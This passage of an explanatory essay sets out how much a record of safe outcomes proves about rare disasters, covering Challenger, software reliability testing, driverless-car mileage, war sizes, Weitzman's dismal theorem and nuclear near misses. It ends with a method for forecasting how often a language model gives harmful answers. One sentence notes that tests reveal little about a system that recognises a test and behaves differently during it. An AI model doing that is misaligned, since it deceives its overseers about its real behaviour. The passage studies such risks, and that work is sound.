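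Some reassurance may be justified, since a house that has stood through a hurricane is probably sturdy. But if the hurricane weakened just before it arrived, the house was never really tested. The researchers call a near miss *resilient* if people take it as evidence that the system can cope, and *vulnerable* if they take it as evidence that disaster nearly happened. The same event can often be described either way. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a guide from an association of workplace-health specialists, resilient near misses substantially reduce the precautions people take, while people who hear about a vulnerable one take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. Emphasizing how close the disaster came thus seems to remove the false comfort without making people more careful than usual.

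### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to keep it in. Gas had eroded these rings on several earlier flights, but each time the crew came home safely, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

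Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

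The 24 earlier flights gave little evidence for choosing between these estimates. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79 per cent chance of completing all 24 without a loss, so the safe record favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Feynman also considered nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

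The damaged rings were also evidence, but NASA officials found them reassuring. On one flight, gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius. In tests, a ring had not failed until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode. If a bridge built to carry a certain load cracks a third of the way through a beam under that load, it has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood what was causing the erosion, so there was no reason to think that the next ring would erode only as far as the last.

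Feynman compared the officials' reliance on past flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. A player knows that the gun is loaded, so a harmless click does not show that the game is safe. NASA's situation differed slightly because nobody knew the true failure rate, so each safe return was weak evidence that it was low. But the erosion was evidence of danger, even on flights that landed safely.

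NASA's managers and Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, also overlooked information in the uneventful flights. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, with temperatures forecast to be near freezing, the company's engineers warned that cold would stiffen the rings. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found a much clearer pattern. All four flights with joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above.

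In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules rather than acting recklessly. Each time the O-rings eroded and the shuttle returned, engineers and managers reviewed the damage, found a reason to accept it, and used that decision as the starting point for the next review. She called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone ignoring the evidence, as long as people compare each flight with the previous one instead of with the original design.

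NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights that landed safely. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Staff were reporting few near misses when *Columbia* launched. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

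### Heuristics that almost always work

A heuristic, or rule of thumb, can have an excellent record even if it ignores a rare danger. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described several such rules in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). In one example, a night guard checks every strange noise and keeps finding only the wind. Eventually he stops checking and always says that nothing is wrong. He is nearly always right, but Alexander points out that the owner could replace him with a rock with the same message written on it.

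Under Bayes' rule, the guard's report has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he would say the same thing whether or not there was a burglar. If burglars come on one night in 1,000, he is correct 99.9 per cent of the time. A second guard, who investigates properly, raises the alarm on 90 per cent of nights with a burglar and 1 per cent of nights without one. She is correct only 99 per cent of the time, so an owner who pays for accuracy will prefer the guard who does nothing.

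Yet the second guard's alarm multiplies the odds of a burglary by 90, raising its probability from 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Most of her alarms are still false, and the owner may get tired of them, but an 8 per cent chance of a burglar is high enough to justify checking the building. When this guard reports that all is well, the chance of a burglary falls to about one in 10,000. To find out which guard is useful, the owner needs to know what each does when someone breaks in, but a year may pass without a break-in unless the owner stages one.

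## What a run of safe outcomes proves

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger* broke up, but that record did little to show whether the managers or the engineers had the better estimate of the risk. Often nobody has offered an estimate. We can then use two short formulas to work out what a clean record shows by itself, provided that every trial carries the same risk and the trials are independent.

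### Two rules for a clean record

The older formula is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. He assumed a uniform prior, meaning that before the first trial every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the chance of success is s, the probability of n successes in a row is s^n, so Bayes' rule gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^n. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the weighted average of s. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, it comes to

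**∫ s^(n+1) ds ÷ ∫ s^n ds = (n + 1)/(n + 2)**

After 24 safe flights, the rule gives a 25/26 chance that the next flight is safe, or about a 4 per cent chance of losing the shuttle. This risk is higher than even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 because the rule starts from a pessimistic prior, a 50 per cent chance of disaster on the first flight. Nobody who believed that would have launched. The rule is still useful because it shows how much confidence a clean record can justify for someone who knows nothing else about the system.

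The other formula, the rule of three, needs no prior. If each trial has a chance f of failing, the probability of n safe trials is (1 − f)^n. The rule finds the value of f at which a clean record has a one-in-20 chance. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. For 24 flights that is roughly 12 per cent, so the shuttle's record was compatible with a risk twelve times as high as the engineers feared.

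Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that a system with a risk above this bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. This is a weaker claim than a 95 per cent probability that the true risk is below 3/n, which is how people often read the bound. Calculating a probability for this particular system requires a prior. With Laplace's uniform prior, the probability that the risk is below 3/n is close to 95 per cent, but with another prior it may not be.

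Under either rule, anyone who wants to claim a risk ten times lower needs about ten times as many safe trials.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems can't practically be tested that many times. Regulators want the critical systems of a civil airliner to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing by testing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

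Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

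They found an exception for programs that act rarely. If a program receives one input a month, testers who can try an input every tenth of a second can cut the same wait to 16 days. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second throughout the flight, so testers have no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should expect after watching a program run for t hours without failure. They assumed that the program fails at some constant but unknown rate λ, and they gave every value of λ the same weight beforehand. A program with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so high rates lose most of their weight as the clean hours accumulate. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives

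**chance of surviving a further s hours = t/(t + s)**

For an observer with no other knowledge, t safe hours support only an even chance of surviving another t. To be 90 per cent sure of getting through some period without failure, that observer needs a clean record nine times as long. A thousand safe hours give about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion more. Laplace's rule gives almost the same result for separate trials: after n successes, the chance of n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), slightly over a half.

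Littlewood and Strigini accept that their prior is unrealistic, because nobody is this ignorant about a program that professionals have built with care. They therefore worked out what an engineer must have believed before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. Suppose she has tested a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. In one of the cases most favourable to testing, she must already have given it a 46 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the test raised her confidence by only four percentage points. Almost all of her confidence came from what she believed before the test, and that belief needs its own justification.

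### Repairs and earlier products

She might point to the faults that testers have already found and fixed. Fixing faults improves a program, but with diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The rest are harder to find, and fixing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failure.

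Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate of improvement in six experimental programs to estimate when repairs would bring them down to the target failure rate. For every program, finding the last bug that needed removing would have taken tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

She might also point to the developer's earlier products. If ten projects have used a method and all have met their target, Laplace's rule gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of doing so, which leaves an 8 per cent chance of falling short. Even this estimate is too favourable, because nobody knows for certain that the first ten met such a demanding target. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, modelled the problem more fully by treating each product's failure rate as a draw from a distribution shared by the whole family. An assessor then has to learn both how reliable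 the earlier products were and how much reliability varies across the family. Companies usually have a lot of data on a few products, which helps with the first question much more than the second. Even when no earlier product had failed, the record raised confidence in a new one only modestly.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument. Cheap computing had made far more simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks the results can be trusted. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

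### The mileage of driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any death would increase the distance required. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

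When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving before selling them. A few million miles could be enough to assess the risk of injuries and ordinary crashes, though, because these are much more common than deaths.

Google's project became Waymo, which reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. By its own figures, they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of those miles. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis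 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Results ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The evidence on injuries is therefore strong, at least for the places where these cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, whereas the figure of 1.09 deaths covers every kind of American road.

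The evidence on deaths is weaker. The total is now close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record with no deaths, and there has been at least one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another vehicle, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the figure for human drivers also counts deaths regardless of blame. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles.

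Kalra and Paddock were right that self-driving cars would be released before they were proven safe. Waymo collected most of its miles while carrying passengers, so the public took part in the trial before its results could show that this was safe. Aviation has relied on evidence from passenger service for much longer.

### Software that may have no fault

An airliner type may make hundreds of millions of flights in its lifetime, but regulators approve it after only about a thousand test flights. Under the rules above, that evidence would not justify approval. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an explanation of why approval may still be reasonable.

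They started from what the assessors of aircraft software do, which is mostly to read requirements, designs and code and check that each matches the others. This work does not measure how often the software fails. What it can do is make the assessors more confident that the software has no dangerous fault at all, in which case it will never fail. Let p be the probability that there is no fault, and q the chance of failure on each demand if there is one. A demand here can be a whole flight. Then

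**chance of surviving n demands = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n**

The first term covers fault-free software, which does not fail, however many demands are made on it. The second covers faulty software that happens not to fail. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the total never falls below p.

The probability that software has no fault is suited to claims about a whole lifetime of use. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, compare it with a failure rate. For 99 per cent confidence that a system will survive 100 demands, its chance of failure must be about one in 10,000 per demand. For the same confidence over 10,000 demands, the chance must be about one in a million. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the software has no fault can be 99 per cent sure that it will survive any number of demands.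 Such confidence is plausible only when a design is simple enough for its makers to have got it entirely right.

Demands met safely also affect the probability of a fault, by an amount that depends on q. Suppose assessors put p at 0.9, leaving a 10 per cent chance of a fault, and the software then meets 1,000 demands safely.

- If q is 0.001, faulty software would have survived with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. The chance of a fault falls to 0.037/(0.9 + 0.037), which is about 3.9 per cent.
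- If q is 0.000001, faulty software would have survived with probability 0.999. The chance of a fault falls from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent.

In the second case we have learned almost nothing from the test, but this hardly matters at first. A fault that causes one failure in a million demands has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one in the next thousand. The fault becomes serious when the software receives millions of demands.

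### Extending confidence in stages

In practice nobody knows q, so Rushby and colleagues assume the value that gives the worst prediction. A large q would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny q is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst value lies in between and depends on how far ahead one looks. The results for software with p = 0.9 after 1,000 safe demands are as follows.

| Further demands | Highest chance of at least one failure, whatever q is |
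|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% |
| Any number | 10% |

A safe record is good evidence of safety over a period much shorter than itself, but weak evidence over a much longer one. Regulators can therefore begin by requiring confidence over only a short period. According to Rushby and colleagues, approving an aircraft requires confidence only in roughly its first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass safely, their flights are added to the record, which then supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. They call this bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes later work that applies the same idea to driverless cars.

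This theory tries to explain why aviation's practice works, but regulators did not derive the practice from it. Rushby and colleagues proposed to test it by checking whether the calculation works with realistic values of p and by asking certifiers whether they find it plausible. Airbus's A320 family had made some 80 million flights by 2013, and Zhao and colleagues report that the company's critical flight-control systems had apparently never had a critical failure. That record is consistent with a high p for those systems, but the assessors had to choose their value of p before any of those flights.

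The method also works only if society can survive the first failure. If a fault brings down one aircraft in a small fleet, the authorities can ground and repair the others.

### When trials are alike or the system changes

All these calculations treat trials as independent. A thousand test flights in mild weather may amount to little more than one test of whether the aircraft flies in mild weather. Damage to the shuttle's O-rings, for example, was far more common in the cold, so a long run of summer launches would have provided little evidence about the risk of launching in January.

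Salako and Zhao measured how much this can matter, using a model with one number for the overall chance of failure and another for the chance that a failure follows a failure, so that failures can cluster. Take a system that fails on 1 per cent of demands. If the demands are independent, it has about a one-in-23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 of them safely, so a clean record is strong evidence that a system is not this unreliable. If every demand instead turns out like the one before, the chance is 99 per cent, and the thousand successes provide only as much evidence as a single success. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and an assessor who assumes full independence can be far too confident. The assumption is most reasonable when demands are rare and the system returns to the same starting state between them.

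The way people keep the record can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. It can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Some entries are also hard to classify. If the car brakes and nothing happens, braking may still have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

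A record of safe outcomes is also evidence about a particular system in particular conditions. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could predict its reliability at the second site from tests at the first. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle freeway construction sites. Driving more miles on city streets would not have tested this. Test records provide the least evidence about a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

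Part of a safety record may still count as evidence after conditions change if assessors can argue that the new conditions are no harder than the old. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves to a setting with fewer difficult situations. With 200 safe scenarios in the new setting and none from the old, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident in the car. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 89.9 per cent. More driving in the old setting would add little, because the assessor's assumptions about the car and about how the two settings are related limit how high the confidence can go.

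### When each step is more dangerous than the last

Sometimes the trials differ because people deliberately go further each time. The *hazard rate* is the chance that harm occurs on the next trial, given that it has not occurred yet. This section has so far assumed that this rate is constant, even if nobody knows its value. If the rate rises, a run of safe outcomes can come just before a disaster.

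In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander describes a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns him that 100 mg may not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. The doctor warns him against 250 mg, and later against 500 mg, but the patient takes each dose without harm. He decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

The patient wrongly treats the doses as repetitions of one trial. By Laplace's rule, three successes would then raise the chance that the next dose is safe to four in five, from one in two at the start. Suppose instead that the doctor began with a 50 per cent chance that the drug is harmless at all these doses, and a 50 per cent chance that it kills above some threshold, equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 mg. As long as the patient survives, the doctor's estimates should change as follows.

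| Next dose | Chance that the drug is harmless | Chance that this dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 50% | 5% |
| 250 mg | 53% | 8% |
| 500 mg | 57% | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 67% | 33% |

The patient is right that his survival is evidence for the drug, and the doctor should admit it. She is also right to worry more about each dose than about the one before. Surviving 500 mg rules out every threshold below 500, so any threshold that exists must lie in the range he is about to cross. Her three warnings were not mistakes, because she thought each of those doses would probably be safe and gave him a 75 per cent chance of surviving all three.

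Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI. When California's legislature considered a bill to require safety tests for models slightly larger than any then in use, some opponents replied that people had already worried about smaller models, which had turned out to be safe. Alexander compares this to citing the 250 mg dose as evidence about 500 mg. His comparison assumes that AI must become dangerous at some level of capability. An opponent could reject that premise, or could expect safeguards to improve as fast as the models do. The safe record of smaller models gives such an opponent some support, as the smaller doses did for the patient. But it cannot show how steeply the danger rises beyond the largest model tried so far, so the two sides have to argue about that on other grounds.

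### Repeated false alarms

Even if the hazard is constant, a few safe steps are only weak evidence against someone who gave a low probability of disaster. Alexander's example is the war in Ukraine, where some people feared that each new type of weapon the United States supplied might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. Suppose the chance of this is 2 per cent each time under one theory and zero under a rival theory. Someone who starts with even odds between them and sees three deliveries pass safely should multiply the odds on the first theory by 0.98 three times, which lowers its probability from 50 per cent to 48.5 per cent. Commentators who said that events had refuted the worriers were treating a 2 per cent warning as a prediction that Russia would use a nuclear weapon.

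Alexander acknowledges that the same arithmetic can count heavily against someone who gives warnings. He imagines a pundit who says before every election that a certain party will abolish elections if it wins. The party wins several times and never abolishes them. She cannot use the doctor's defence, because there is no reason to think that this risk must rise with each election as a drug's danger rises with the dose. If she gave a 90 per cent chance each time, three safe elections divide the odds in her favour by 1,000. Someone who at first trusted her and a friend who thought the chance negligible equally would have put the chance that the party would abolish elections if it won at 45 per cent, and should now put it below 0.1 per cent. If she had said 2 per cent each time, they should still trust her almost as much as before.

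When people stop trusting someone's warnings, they should only return to the estimate of the risk they would have had without them. If a pundit predicts every January that an ageing dictator will die that year, and he lives, listeners should go back to the actuarial tables. Those tables still show his chance of dying rising each year, and the pundit's errors do not lower it.

A long run of safe outcomes can still count against someone who warns of a 2 per cent risk at each step. If she repeats that warning through 100 safe steps, with no reason to expect the hazard to rise, her forecasts gave the whole run only a 13 per cent chance, and the evidence favours, by more than seven to one, a rival who said there was no danger. Listeners cannot make this calculation if she says only that disaster "might" come next time, so they should ask her for a number, and for her reasons if she thinks it rises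 with each step.

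## Estimating the largest disasters from smaller ones

Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody has seen, because many kinds of large disaster also happen on a smaller scale. Engineers who build sea walls against floods higher than any on record have plenty of records of lower ones. If the same process produces floods of every size, they can measure how quickly floods become rarer as height increases, and extend the curve beyond the highest flood so far. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this. Its main result is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of only three types of distribution. An analyst can therefore fit a curve to the largest events alone, without knowing what produced the rest.

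### Power laws

Earthquakes, forest fires and wars all become rarer with size in roughly the same way. Above some minimum size m, the chance that an event is at least as large as x is

**P(size ≥ x) = (m/x)^a**

This is a power law, and a is its tail exponent. If a is 1, events at least ten times as large are ten times as rare. A low exponent gives a *fat-tailed distribution*, in which very large events are frequent enough to account for most of the total harm. Human heights don't follow a power law, but Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines an America where they do, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few thousand of these Americans would probably get the average badly wrong.

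The exponent has the largest effect on estimates for the events people know least about. Suppose an insurer sees 1,000 warehouse fires a year that each cost at least £10,000, and wants to know how often to expect one that costs at least £10 million.

| Tail exponent | Fires costing at least £100,000 | Fires costing at least £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 a year | One a year |
| 1.3 | 50 a year | One every 8 years |
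| 1.5 | 32 a year | One every 32 years |

Changing the exponent from 1.0 to 1.3 halves the estimate for the medium fires but divides the estimate for the largest by eight. An insurer with 1,000 records a year can measure the exponent well, but historians of war have far fewer.

### The long peace

In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, argued that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that each year carries the same chance of a new war. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million. Both claims held up. The power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with a tail exponent of about 0.53, give or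 take 0.07. (Clauset reports it as 1.53, because he writes the formula for wars of exactly size x.)

Many scholars think that large wars became less likely after 1945. Large wars, which Clauset defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept each war's start date and drew its size at random from the historical list. About 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the real one.

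By Bayes' rule, finding such a quiet stretch in the record can favour a real change by at most about 1.6 to 1, even if the change made such a stretch certain. Someone who had predicted the peace in 1945 would deserve more credit, because the simulations count quiet stretches at any point in the record, not only after 1945.

Clauset then extended the post-war pattern into the future to find when it would differ clearly from simulated histories in which nothing had changed. The peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Even if no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

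If nothing has changed, Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in the next 100 years, or about one every 161 years on average. This estimate is sensitive to the exponent. With a single fitted curve, an exponent of 0.46 implies one such war about every 130 years, and an exponent of 0.60 implies one about every 375. Clauset's own figure is an average over many curves he fitted to resampled data.

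Other statisticians have found signs of a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest, and put the most likely date of a change at 1950. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) describes an earlier test that pointed to 1965, and another that found a change only under some definitions of a large war. Clauset accepts that 95 wars are too few to rule out a modest change. He told the magazine Nautilus that a model that included who fought, where and why might detect one sooner. His result is best read as a limit on what counting wars can show, since people may have other good reasons to think alliances or trade have made large wars less likely.

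A good fit also does not explain why small and large wars follow the same law. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) looked for an explanation in yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. The study divided each year's deaths in a war by the previous year's. In civil wars, a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. There were fewer interstate wars, and the study could not detect a difference between the two likelihoods in them. A war can therefore become enormous by escalating several times, even if its first year was ordinary.

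Civil wars, however, tended to de-escalate once they had become very large, while interstate wars kept the same risk of escalating further. Someone who extrapolated from small civil wars without knowing this would probably predict too many huge ones.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Uncertainty about an exponent is one example of uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that when people have to learn this variation from limited data, they should give extreme outcomes more probability than they would if they knew it.

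Suppose the yearly change in some quantity follows a bell curve around zero. If we know that its standard deviation, a measure of the typical change, is 1, the chance of a change above 5 is one in 3.5 million. But we may have only estimated the standard deviation as 1, from ten past years. If it is really 2, the chance is about one in 160. Someone who starts with no firm view about the standard deviation and averages over all its possible values should put the chance at about one in 3,700.

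After 100 years of data, the chance falls to about one in 800,000, which is still four times as high as it would be if the standard deviation were known. This ratio is larger for more extreme changes, reaching several million for a change above 10. Averaging over the unknown standard deviation replaces the bell curve with a distribution whose far tail falls like a power law. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law for any finite amount of data.

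The prior therefore still affects estimates of the far tail. Most of the data lie in the middle of the distribution, so people with different priors will come to agree about ordinary years. But the probability they assign to the worst years depends on how plausible they initially found a very large standard deviation. If one of them had ruled it out, their estimates for those years could still differ by a factor of thousands.

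Weitzman combined this result with the assumption that a loss hurts more when people have less left. In a formula economists often use, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected harm is then finite only if the probabilities of larger losses fall fast enough to offset the growing harm. They do with a bell curve of known width, but with the fatter tail they don't, so the expected harm is infinite and society should be willing to pay any amount to avoid even a remote chance of ruin. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem because ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't produce a useful recommendation in this case.

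The economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distribution, but objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One condition, as the journalist Ronald Bailey explains, is that societies would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a catastrophe, however unlikely. People do not treat the risk of their own death this way, since they still drive to the shops. If the harm from a catastrophe has a limit, the expected harm is finite and cost-benefit analysis works again.

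According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus also thought the right policy depends on whether society can use new knowledge in time. If the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected, governments may be able to cut emissions faster. This is a good reply for harms that develop slowly, but not for sudden and irreversible ones.

Anthoff and Tol later looked for the theorem's fat tails in estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. They found none in the estimates from two of three climate-economy models. The third model's estimates had fat tails with enough weight on the distant future, and a wider set of published estimates did not rule them out.

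Nordhaus's objection refutes the infinite result but leaves most of Weitzman's statistical argument intact. Limiting the harm makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends on how much probability an analyst assigns to extreme outcomes, for which there is very little data. Replying to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

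### Near misses at nuclear power stations

Engineers have too few reactor accidents to count, but they have many near misses, and they can estimate how close each one came to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to do this. A precursor is an event that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if more equipment had failed. The estimate is

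**expected accidents = sum over all types of precursor of (frequency × chance that it leads to core damage)**

The second number comes from a model of the sequences of failures that can cause a plant to lose its cooling. The NRC (1999) describes how its staff match the failures that occurred to these sequences and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Imagine a plant that has lost its connection to the grid and relies on two diesel generators. If each fails to start one time in 100, independently of the other, both will fail one time in 10,000. If engineers could restore power in time in nine out of ten such cases, the chance of core damage is one in 100,000. If one generator was already broken that day, the chance is one in 1,000.

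The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) estimates how likely real reactor incidents were to lead to core damage. When a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power in July 2024, analysts put the chance at four in a million. The programme generally counts an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. It found 74 precursors in the decade to 2024. Two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so a mistake about either would affect the total more than mistakes about dozens of the others.

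This method's estimates can be compared roughly with what happened. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* lists the results for 1969 to 2005, when the NRC assessed 63,005 events and conditions. The chance of core damage was above one in a million in 262 of them. Of these, 26 were above one in 1,000 and three were above one in ten. The list gives only a range of probabilities for each event, so the expected number of accidents is between 0.36, using the lowest value in each range, and 3.6, using the highest. American power reactors had one severe core accident in those years, at Three Mile Island in 1979.

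This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three Mile Island is presumably one of the three most serious events on the list, so it appears in both the prediction and the outcome. Without it, the method predicts between about 0.26 and 2.6 accidents, and there were none. The last decade is an even weaker test. If each of its two worst precursors had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the method would predict only about 0.003 accidents from all 74 precursors, so a decade without one would have been almost certain.

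The chance that a precursor becomes an accident is also harder to estimate than how often precursors occur. An analyst who multiplies the failure rates of two generators to estimate the chance of losing both assumes that no single event will disable them together. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami knocked out almost all of the emergency diesel generators, and analysts could not have estimated the likelihood of that from records of individual generators failing to start. Cold War near misses are even harder to analyse this way, because the remaining safeguard was often one officer's judgement.

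### Rare behaviour in language models

If a developer tests a language model on 1,000 prompts and sees no dangerous answer, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about three in 1,000. Once released, such models may answer billions of prompts a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each prompt came to producing the dangerous answer.

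A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it usually refuses might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They could often calculate it without first observing a harmful answer, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a particular harmful sentence gives the chance that the model will produce it.

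They then ranked the prompts and asked how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. They found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same fraction. To make a forecast, they fitted a straight line to the ten highest-scoring prompts on a suitable scale and extended it to larger n.

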